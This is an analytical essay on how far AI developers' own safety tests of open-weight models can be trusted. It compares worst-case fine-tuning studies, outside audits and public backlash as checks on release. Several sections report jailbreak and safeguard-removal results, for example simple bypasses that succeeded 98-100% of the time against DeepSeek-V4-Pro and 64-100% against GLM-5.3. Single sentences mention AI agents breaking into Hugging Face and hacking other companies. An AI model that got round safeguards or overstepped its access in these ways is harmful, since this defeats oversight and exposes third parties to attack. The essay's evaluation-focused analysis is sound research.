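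Suppose an adviser gains if a client overestimates the value of a jar of coins worth $20. If the adviser doesn't disclose this interest, the adviser says $25 and the client, being a little cautious, guesses $23. If the adviser does disclose it, the adviser says $30 and the client subtracts $4, guessing $26. The client discounts the advice by twice as much after disclosure but is wrong by $6 instead of $3.

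Experimental results differ on how common this is. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used real jars of coins and advisers who had a reputation to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that other experiments found feedback, sanctions and social norms could reduce the harmful effects, but argue that disclosure tends to work in laboratories where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain co-authored the original experiments, so he has a stake in this dispute. The argument is still persuasive for sincere bias, because an adviser who feels impartial will sound impartial, and the client cannot tell how far to discount the advice.

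Disclosure helps even less when the people at risk are not receiving advice. Zuckerberg openly said that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, and a regulator or journalist could take that into account when reading Meta's safety claims. But a pensioner targeted by a fraudster using a published model never relied on those claims, so knowing about Meta's interests would not protect him.

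### How far this applies to AI developers

A developer that tests its own model does the job of the Gujarat auditors while having the factory's stake in the result. The auditors were at least separate firms, and the regulator could take away their licences for false reports. In most countries, no authority has to approve an AI developer's tests before it publishes the weights. Developers may therefore be more tempted to skew their results. But inventing a test score is risky if the weights are about to become public, because anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test.

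Drug trials are a closer parallel, since the company tests its own product, employs real scientists and may have a lot of money at stake. A developer has even more freedom than a drug company in choosing a comparison. It can measure its model against the strongest existing one, which makes the added risk look small, or against a search engine, which makes it look larger. It can also run many tests and publish only some of them. The equivalent of trial registration, which OpenAI did not do with GPT-2, would be to announce before testing begins the tests, the comparison and the result that would stop a release, and then to publish every result.

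Sincere bias is probably hardest to detect in a release decision, because there is no agreed correct answer. Researchers could compare the students' guesses with a judge's award, and the auditors' readings with the engineers'. Outsiders can check whether a model refuses a dangerous request, but nobody can look up the probability that it will contribute to a disaster. In the earlier example of a risky model, publication benefited society if that probability was below 0.7%. A hopeful reading of the evidence that turned an estimate of 0.8% into 0.6% would reverse the decision, and no retest could reveal the bias.

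Developers publish models repeatedly, so they get more feedback than a student gets from a single negotiation. If users find that a developer exaggerated a model's safety, they can distrust its next report. This feedback works for common problems but poorly for rare ones. If each release carried a 1% chance of disaster, a developer that published ten models would have about a 90% chance of seeing no disaster. Its staff might well conclude from this record that their judgement was sound.

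The staff may also share the risk. An engineer who thinks a model could help someone start a pandemic has a personal reason to take the danger seriously, which a factory's auditor may lack. But the same engineer may own shares in the company and is unlikely to be a victim of fraud that is cheap to commit. Separating the people who assess danger from those responsible for sales may help. Duflo and colleagues cite research on a credit rating agency whose internal monitoring team judged complex debts more accurately than its more business-minded ratings team.

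All of this also applies to decisions to withhold weights. The diabetes trials paid for by competitors are a reason to be careful when a company that sells access to a closed model warns about a competitor's open one. Outsiders can at least test the open model themselves. If a company says its own closed model is too dangerous to publish, outsiders usually cannot check that claim unless the company lets them examine the model.

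## Developers' safety tests checked against outside tests

Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the developer's safety tests. In the few cases where both the developer and outsiders have published figures, the outsiders have broadly confirmed the developer's claims about the model's abilities. They have also found that safeguards fail far more often than a count of refused requests would suggest. Several developers have published too little for anyone to check their results.

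### What a test has to measure

Developers often report an open model's safety as the share of harmful requests it refuses. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that this share describes only the published version, which an attacker can alter before using it. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it not to refuse and trained it further in biology, it beat human experts, who scored about 20%.

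A credible assessment therefore removes the safeguards and then measures what the model can do. The developer should also try to make the model better at the dangerous task, since a capable attacker might do the same. A worst-case fine-tuning test includes both steps. A former OpenAI employee argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies underestimate the risk if they don't test these specially trained versions. According to the essay, only OpenAI had committed to doing so, and there was limited evidence that it kept that commitment.

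A model's safety test score means little without something to compare it with. A developer can compare it with a fixed threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a known virus, to find out whether the model is dangerous at all. To estimate the marginal risk of releasing the model, the developer can compare it with models that people can already download. Both comparisons are needed because a dangerous model may be only slightly more capable than the last dangerous one.

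### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a worst-case test on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open models it released in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who understood machine learning and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not train such a model from scratch. They played the attacker, using OpenAI's best training methods to produce one version of the model for biology and another for hacking.

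The table compares the biology version with human experts on four tests, using figures from the study and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Experts' scores | Altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating biological threats | About 20% | Higher |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge | 63% (better than four in five experts), 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
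| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median expert), 54% (stricter benchmark) | Lower than both |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (better than four in five experts) | Lower |

The altered gpt-oss knew a lot, but it was worse than good experts at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI calls a model's biological capability "High" if it would give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It had already judged its closed model o3 to be below High. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice test and lower on the other three, so OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below High too.

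The researchers trained the model on 264 practice hacking challenges and tested it on harder ones. It scored 3 percentage points lower than o3, but the margins of error were several points wide, so o3 may not have been better. OpenAI considered both models well below its threshold. Neither could break into any of five simulated computer networks without help. The extra training achieved little because the model mostly failed for reasons that weren't specific to hacking, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon.

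OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open models: DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance it. They say these results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

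Some of the study's shortcuts weakened the case for that decision. The researchers did not fine-tune the Chinese models, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those models and made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison. They also published an unfavorable finding about one of OpenAI's precautions. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology-related material in gpt-oss's training data, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model trained without that reduction.

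Other shortcuts could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training datasets and simple software tools, and did not try to restore the biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker who used more data and better tools, and restored that knowledge, might get more from the model. Few outsiders could check this, because repeating the study with the budget it assumes would cost millions of dollars.

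### What outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: the AI evaluator METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. It gave them an early draft of the study and unpublished details of the training data, and answered their questions for an hour.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. For example, it added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and built the test with unpublished procedures so that the model could not have seen the answers online.

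OpenAI's reasons for turning down the other three urgent recommendations are public:

- The reviewers wanted all the tests to let the model generate several candidate answers and choose the best, which might have raised its scores. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little gain from the rest.
- They wanted to know how much an attacker could gain by combining an open model with closed ones that refuse some requests. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions used in most of its tests, so the comparison would reveal little.
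- They wanted OpenAI to drop the test with published procedures from its criteria for High, because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it provided a unique safety signal.

gpt-oss did badly on the test with published procedures, so keeping that test made it easier to conclude that the model was below High. But the conclusion did not depend on that choice alone, because the model also fell short on the new test with unpublished procedures.

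SecureBio also tested an altered version of gpt-oss. It performed about as well as o3 on average, which supported OpenAI's conclusion about the threshold. But it scored 3 to 5 points higher than R1, the strongest open model at the time, which suggests that releasing gpt-oss would have added some risk. Moonshot and Alibaba then released new models, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they were competitive with the altered gpt-oss. The marginal risk of gpt-oss therefore shrank while OpenAI was assessing it, even though the model's capabilities hadn't changed.

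SecureBio's agreement is also limited because OpenAI had altered the model that SecureBio tested. SecureBio could measure what that version could do, but not whether someone else would have got more out of the same weights.

### Assurances with fewer figures

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a wider range of tests on the company's open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's own tests covered dangerous knowledge in fields such as chemistry and hacking, everyday misuse, and harmful prompts in text, images and sound across 17 languages. Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested weapons knowledge and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage.

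Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study to estimate the worst case. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It says it considered factors besides test scores, such as whether the model's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

In Thinking Machines' own tests, including those on dangerous fields, both models' results were in line with those of other open models. But the company gives no scores, so a reader cannot check how close the results were. It released the models first and planned to publish its conditions for stopping a release later. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists estimating worst-case and marginal risk among the research problems it wants to fund. The company evidently regards the methods behind its own conclusion as unfinished,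 as they generally are across the field.

When Meta announced that Muse Spark Open had met its thresholds for release, it put detailed results in a model card and said a full evaluation report would be available soon. Anyone could already download the weights, so the full report would come too late for outsiders to object before the release. In the announcement, Meta reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" but doesn't mention any test of a version with those safeguards removed.

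The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta's full report on its closed model Muse Spark, covers only the risks of deploying the model within Meta AI, the company's own service, and so not the risks of publishing its weights.

DeepSeek disclosed even less about its V3.2 model, released in late 2025. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* notes that the model's documentation mentions no pre-release safety tests, though DeepSeek may have run some without publishing the results. Transformer thought the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but objected that a developer that doesn't test its models won't know when one becomes dangerous.

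If DeepSeek did test V3.2, it had little to lose by publishing the results. A company may have good reasons to keep some details of a biological weapons test secret, but those reasons do not apply to the fact that it ran one.

### A perfect refusal rate

In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine of FAR.AI tested a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), they report that it refused 100% of harmful requests when they asked directly, but that three simple ways of getting round the refusals succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area they tested, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. The quickest took an attacker about 15 minutes and had been public since an earlier DeepSeek model.

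The answers were also useful. Struppek and colleagues found that the model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming after they bypassed its refusals. A developer could therefore truthfully report a perfect refusal rate even if almost anyone could get detailed help from the model after trying for an afternoon.

FAR.AI ran these tests through DeepSeek's own API, so they also show that a customer could misuse the model under closed access, without downloading anything, although DeepSeek could respond by adding filters. FAR.AI did not compare V4-Pro's abilities with those of other models, so the tests show how weak the safeguards were but not how much harm the release made possible.

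### Government tests of Chinese models

The American and British governments both test open models from China. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it was released. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from six months earlier, and its cybersecurity abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier.

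CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison, but it seemed harder to manipulate than other Chinese open models. CAISI adds that its tests only tried different kinds of prompts, and that people who run an open model themselves can bypass its safeguards however well it resists prompts. A good result on such a test therefore doesn't replace testing an altered model.

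CAISI may also be biased. It is part of a government that competes with China in AI and that, in the same month, considered banning American companies from using Chinese open models. A ban would have been easier to justify if the models looked dangerous, but CAISI also reported results in GLM-5.2's favour.

The UK's AI Security Institute used the same model, GLM-5.2, to estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. It found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. A developer that justifies a release by citing closed models' lead therefore needs recent figures.

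Government test results have so far come too late to affect the release of the models tested. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai had published the weights. If Z.ai had given CAISI the model more than three weeks earlier, it could have considered the results before deciding whether to publish.

### GLM-5.3 and a competitor's warning

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3. It announced the model in August 2026 and had specifically trained it to find security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). Z.ai gave selected partners early access and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted by Baptista and Chen of Reuters, knew of no earlier case in which a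 Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights.

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August, three days ahead of its own deadline (noze, *GLM-5.3*). CAISI published an assessment on 17 September and Anthropic published one on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to trusted defenders because it could build sophisticated exploits by itself. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises their scores. The security firm Irregular published further results in October (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

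| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, the developer | Finding known security flaws | 84.5% | Higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Anthropic, a competitor | Building a complete exploit for a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Taking full control of open-source programs | 4% of 100 tasks | Mythos Preview: 6%, GLM-5.2: 0% |
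| Irregular, a security firm | Multi-stage cyberattacks | 3 of 13 at least once | The best result for an open model |

The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be due to chance. In another trial, an Anthropic researcher let GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

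Anthropic gains if customers distrust a cheap open model. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) describes substantial commercial interests in the dispute, in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes Anthropic. Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3 also supported its call for mandatory safety tests.

Its main finding nevertheless looks sound. CAISI, which does not sell models, had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model in cybersecurity, and Irregular's results and Z.ai's own scores also support the finding. Anthropic also seems to have had little commercial reason to report that a free model nearly matches one it had considered too dangerous to release widely, although by September it had newer models to sell.

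Anthropic's comparison of safeguards deserves more caution. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get round GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques never worked on Claude. But Anthropic screens requests to Claude with separate filters, and no one can force people who download a model to use such filters. Part of the difference therefore comes from Claude being closed and GLM-5.3 being open, and only part from Z.ai's efforts. Anthropic could also have prepared Claude for these techniques, since its own staff knew about them.

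Even so, Z.ai's strengthened safeguards seem to have achieved little. Vonk estimates that removing them costs about $1,200, far less than the millions that OpenAI assumed its hypothetical attacker could spend. Z.ai had also planned to restrict the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users, but it cannot verify who runs a downloaded copy.

A competitor's tests supported Z.ai's account of what GLM-5.3 could do but contradicted its assurance about safeguards. Incentives may partly explain the difference. A high score for finding flaws attracts programmers and security firms, so Z.ai had a commercial reason to publish it. OpenAI had no such reason to advertise gpt-oss's extensive knowledge of biological threats.

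### Choices that change the score

Even careful testers can get very different numbers for the same model. CAISI gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a score of 32%, higher than GLM-5.2's, on ExploitBench, a test of the steps needed to turn a software flaw into an attack. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint American and British test in which Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious step, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks. The 32% reflects progress on earlier steps. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, reached the most serious step on 20 tasks on average.

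Advocates of restricting Kimi K3 could quote the 32% and its defenders could quote the zero, and both numbers are accurate. For a release decision, the number of completed attacks matters most for immediate harm, while progress on earlier steps is an early sign of what the next model may do. GLM-5.3 came out only weeks later, and Anthropic got 50 complete exploits from it.

Test results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A tester could report either figure. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking challenge to solve three-quarters of them. They thought this might be practical for a wealthy attacker searching for flaws in a copy of some software, but would deter an attacker who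 had to stay unnoticed on someone else's network.

Developers have similar freedom in setting time limits. noze notes that on one hacking test, Z.ai adjusted each model's time limit according to how fast the model produced text. This makes sense for comparing skill, because a model shouldn't fail merely for running on a slower computer. It is less suitable for predicting attacks, because a defender who needs a day to repair a flaw needs to know how many real hours an attack would take.

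A developer that sets or changes a threshold after seeing the result can also justify almost any decision. The altered gpt-oss passed the 63% threshold on practical laboratory knowledge but not the 80% threshold, so it was either better than most experts or not yet at expert level, depending on the threshold. OpenAI published both, which lets readers disagree with its interpretation.

### The Llama 4 ranking

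A developer can also test one version of a model and publish another. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised the Maverick model's second place on LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had submitted an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, as it noted in small print, and published a different one. LMArena later ranked the published version about 30 places lower.

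LMArena tightened its rules and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the submitted model was a custom version. Meta replied that it experiments with many kinds of custom variant and that developers could now adapt the published model. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, denied the separate charge, mentioned in *Life After Llama*, that test answers had contaminated the training data. He attributed the uneven quality that users noticed to early problems with the software that ran the model.

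Meta disclosed the difference in the small print, but few customers reading about a second-place model would have realised that they couldn't download it. The episode is good evidence of selective measurement whether or not Meta meant to mislead anyone.

A developer can raise its score by testing several versions of a model and reporting only the highest result, even when no version is better than the others. Suppose it submits ten equally good versions to a ranking whose scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 15 points above the versions' true level. A developer that wanted a low danger score could likewise report only the lowest of ten, much as a drug company can publish only its favourable trials.

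Llama 4's ranking measured how much people liked its answers, not how dangerous it was, so it doesn't show that Meta understated any risk. But safety tests can also be run on a different version from the one released. Wallace and colleagues state that they tested a near-final version of gpt-oss rather than the one OpenAI released. They said the two had similar abilities, which anyone can check for the unaltered model because its weights are public. If developers published a fingerprint of the tested file with their results, outsiders could confirm that it was the version released.

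### Grading the developers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of outside experts grades leading companies in several areas, including risk assessment. The panel uses public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the edition that Transformer covered in late 2025, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind got Cs.

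The index makes it harder for a company to claim that its practices are normal or good when experts think otherwise. But the panel does not repeat the companies' tests, so it can't discover that a reported score is wrong. The panel also depends on what companies disclose, so a developer that tests thoroughly in secret may get a lower grade than one that publishes a weak test in full, although outsiders have less reason to trust results they cannot see.

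The institute also has an interest in the results, because poor grades support its campaign. Its president, Max Tegmark, blamed the low grades on there being "fewer regulations on AI than on making sandwiches". Using outside experts reduces this problem, but the institute still chooses the experts and the questions.

The index's main weakness for judging release decisions is that it grades companies rather than models. An overall grade for Meta could not show whether the company had tested Muse Spark Open with the safeguards removed. Grading each release would show this if the grade recorded whether the developer had tested an altered version, which models it used as a baseline, what result would have stopped the release, and whether it published all the scores before the weights.

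## Public backlash and reputation as checks on release

Outside testers can show that a model is dangerous or that its safeguards are weak, but they can't stop the developer from publishing the weights. The developer may still hold back for fear of losing customers, investors or political goodwill. That fear can prevent a release only if it arises before publication, but in the best-known cases most of the criticism came afterwards.

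| Model | Weights out | Main criticism | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica | November 2022 | Within days | Meta closed the public demo |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | December 2023 | Runway removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024 |
| LLaMA | Leaked in March 2023 | June and September 2023 | Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023 |
| Llama, used by Chinese military researchers | 2023 | November 2024 | Meta called the use unauthorised |
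| GLM-5.3 | 25 August 2026 | 17 August to 29 October 2026 | Z.ai published after a delay it had already announced |

### Criticism after publication

Meta built Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific articles, to help researchers summarise papers and write scientific code, and let anyone try it on a website. According to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*, experts found its answers biased and often false, and Meta took the website down. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reports that the team said researchers could still get the models. Snoswell and Burgess (2022) noted in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that the code was still available to anyone.

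Closing the website could still reduce harm, because a casual reader who might mistake invented science for real science was more likely to visit a website than to install a model. But the website was the only part of the release that Meta could switch off.

Fear of embarrassment had not made the team careful beforehand. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2023), one member recalled that only eight people had worked on Galactica and that they were overstretched. They released the demo without checks, although they knew what critics might say. The outcry also did not depend only on how bad the fault was. AIPressRoom points out that OpenAI launched ChatGPT two weeks later. ChatGPT also invented facts but became hugely popular.

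The harm from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was far more serious and took longer to come to light. In December 2023, 14 months after the weights came out, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* identified hundreds of known child abuse images in a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, told Fortune (2023) that legitimate websites could stop offering versions of the model for download. Hugging Face and Civitai, another model-sharing site, later received questions for an article in the AI Incident Database about why they hosted the model.

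Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024. It called this a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Public criticism may have prompted the removal, but Runway did not say so. Removal probably made the model harder for newcomers to find, but it did little about people who already had copies. A case study by the child-safety group Thorn, published in November 2024, found that adapted versions of the model were still the most popular means of making child sexual abuse images in abusers' dark-web communities (Partnership on AI, 2024).

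Criticism that comes too late to affect one model's release may still influence the next. In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg about the LLaMA leak, six weeks before Meta published Llama 2. Meta released Llama 2 anyway and also allowed commercial use. That September, protesters outside Meta's San Francisco office accused the company of "irreversible proliferation". Meta kept publishing its leading models until 2025. Public criticism may have led Meta to test them more thoroughly, but there is no public sign that the pressure prevented a release.

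In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters to gather and process intelligence. Meta said its terms forbade this and that one outdated model hardly mattered, given how much China was investing in AI. Meta may have been right about the added risk, since the model was small and old. Three days after the report, Meta announced it was making Llama available to American defence agencies and their contractors. Meta thereby answered the political charge that Llama was helping China more than the United States, but it could not take back copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

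### The warnings about GLM-5.3

The strongest case of 2026 is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, because some of the criticism came while the company could still have changed its mind. The previous model, GLM-5.2, had already caused alarm. Nine days after Z.ai published its weights, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security firms had found the model about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. One firm also suggested that Z.ai might have illegally distilled it from American models. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

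When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. It also admitted that it could not control what people did with them after release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Three days later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Brockman was poorly placed to give this warning, because OpenAI sells a competing model and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August.

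The criticism of GLM-5.2 may have led Z.ai to plan the delay. But the delay also suited Z.ai's business, since it let the company advertise the model's power and offer early access to selected security partners. The delay was also short. In the earlier example of a flaw in software on a million computers, an 11-day head start for defenders would leave about 967,000 of them exposed. Anthropic had given trusted defenders more than four months with Claude Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found over 10,000 flaws in important software.

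The detailed criticism from CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular followed in September and October, too late for Z.ai to act on it except in its next model. Other developers could act on it sooner. Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits in October, and DeepSeek added its second approval in December. Both may have learned from the reaction to GLM-5.3, though Beijing's proposed export controls gave them another reason for caution.

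Criticism stopped the release of Connor Leahy's copy of GPT-2, described earlier. Leahy had announced the release date in advance and asked people to change his mind. Few developers invite objections so openly. OpenAI gave four months' notice of gpt-oss and used some of that time for extra safety tests, but it asked developers how to make the model useful, not whether to release it.

### Anger at caution

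Developers also face criticism when they withhold or delay a release. Researchers ridiculed OpenAI for withholding GPT-2, and users of image generators were just as hostile to safety measures. In 2022 Stability AI, which had worked on Stable Diffusion with Runway, delayed version 1.5 to consider its risks, and users complained about the wait. Runway then published the weights itself. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take them down but soon withdrew the request.

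A month later Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data of version 2.0. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, said that an open model could not safely be trained on both images of children and sexual images, because users could combine them. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that some users accused the company of censorship. Within about two weeks Stability AI released version 2.1 with a looser filter, saying that the earlier filter had removed too many ordinary pictures of people. Many users stayed with version 1.5, which abusers also preferred.

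Strict licences also annoy users. In July 2023 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected to Meta calling Llama 2 open source when its licence excluded some companies and some uses. The excluded uses included crime and weapons, so the objection applied to Meta's rules against misuse as well as to its commercial terms. In 2026 Meta fully met this objection by releasing Muse Glimmer under a licence that allowed any use. The change removed little protection, because the old rules had not stopped the Chinese researchers.

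Closed developers face the same pressure. Altman admitted to users on Reddit, where many people want models they can run themselves, that OpenAI had been on "the wrong side of history."

Even critics of a company often praise openness. After Meta released Glimmer and promised the weights of a stronger model, Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future called Zuckerberg out of touch but agreed with him about open models. Lane objected that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in advanced AI development, citing incidents in which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies. Meta had two months to reconsider releasing the stronger model, and published it after extra safety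 training.

Elizabeth Seger, whose 2023 study warned against opening the most capable models, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a concentration of power (*Media Monitor*, 2026). Such praise can reflect a sound judgement of the public interest, but developers hear it whether or not a particular release is safe. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, for example, describes a model with unexpectedly strong hacking skills and ends by telling developers to "keep the new models coming".

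Developers can also win praise for caution. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who said Z.ai's delay showed that Chinese developers' handling of open-weight risks was "becoming more sophisticated". But Wagner studies AI governance, and a developer depends more on programmers, who choose which model to use. Programmers notice a delay at once and know what they are missing. The people a release might harm usually don't know they are at risk until it has harmed them, so they have no reason to thank a developer for waiting.

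### When reputation can restrain a developer

Reputation can restrain a developer only if somebody notices the harm and traces it to a particular model, and the publicity hurts the developer. Suppose that a scandal over a crime would cost a developer $1 billion in sales, and that there is a 50% chance criminals will use its model for such a crime. Suppose also that, if they do, investigators have a 40% chance of finding out that AI was involved. If the criminals downloaded the weights, and investigators who knew AI was involved had a 25% chance of identifying the model, the developer's expected loss would be $50 million. If the criminals used an API that kept records, and the chance of identification was 90%, the expected loss would be $180 million. Publishing the weights can therefore weaken the reputational penalty for the same crime, much as it weakens legal liability.

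Backlash is also a weaker check when it comes late. Critics caught Galactica's errors within days, while Meta was still promoting it. The report about the Chinese military came 20 months after LLaMA leaked, and by then Meta could dismiss the model as outdated. A manager who expects to change jobs before a scandal breaks has even less to fear from it.

Fraud and hacking often meet none of these conditions, because the victims may never learn that a criminal used a model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was an exception because investigators could examine the images and the training data. But the public mostly criticized the dataset and the websites that hosted the model, and Runway was able to leave quietly.

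### What studies of other companies measured

Economists estimate reputational losses from share prices. If a company worth $10 billion reveals misconduct and its shares fall 3% more than the market, the extra drop is a $300 million loss. If investors expect $40 million in fines and compensation, researchers attribute most of the remaining $260 million to lost reputation, meaning that customers and lenders will trust the company less.

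These losses can be large. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) studied American companies punished for misleading accounts and estimated that the reputational loss was over 7.5 times the legal penalties. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo (2017) found reputational losses nearly nine times the fines at companies punished by British financial regulators, but they found these losses only when the misconduct hurt customers or investors, not when it hurt third parties.

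Pollution is closer to the release of a dangerous model, because the victims need not be the company's customers. Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) found that American companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so reputational damage added little to the loss. In all three studies, an authority had also found wrongdoing. Publishing weights is usually legal, so investors may react even less to it.

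If the same pattern holds for AI, customers are likely to care more about the faults in GLM-5.3 that affect them directly than about those that harm other people. Irregular found that the model repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne. A company that uses the model to write software has much more reason to worry about that than about the model helping somebody else break into a hospital's computers.

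Public criticism has changed conduct elsewhere in AI. In 2018 an audit named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii for selling face-analysis software that often misidentified the sex of darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini (2019) tested the companies again and found that their error rates for this group had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still had error rates of 31% and 23%. The companies were not chosen at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. But the result suggests that naming a company can work when the fault is embarrassing and the company can correct it. The three companies could improve their software for every customer at once because they sold it as an online service, whereas a developer that has published weights can correct only the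 copies people choose to replace.

### A famous brand, an unknown laboratory and a foreign company

Meta has more to lose from a scandal than most developers because politicians, advertisers and billions of users know its name. A well-known company is most vulnerable when the harm happens inside its own product. Meta shut the Galactica website within three days. But few people would give up Instagram because a stranger had misused Llama, and the senators' letter did not stop the next release.

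A small laboratory has less business to lose and may gain a lot from attention. It can also see how people react to a model before putting its name to it. Z.ai let users try one of its smaller models, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the name Ox Alpha. The company confirmed that the model was its own only after it had become popular, and published the weights. If users had found something alarming, Z.ai could have kept quiet about having made the model. People who publish adapted models under a pseudonym can avoid blame altogether.

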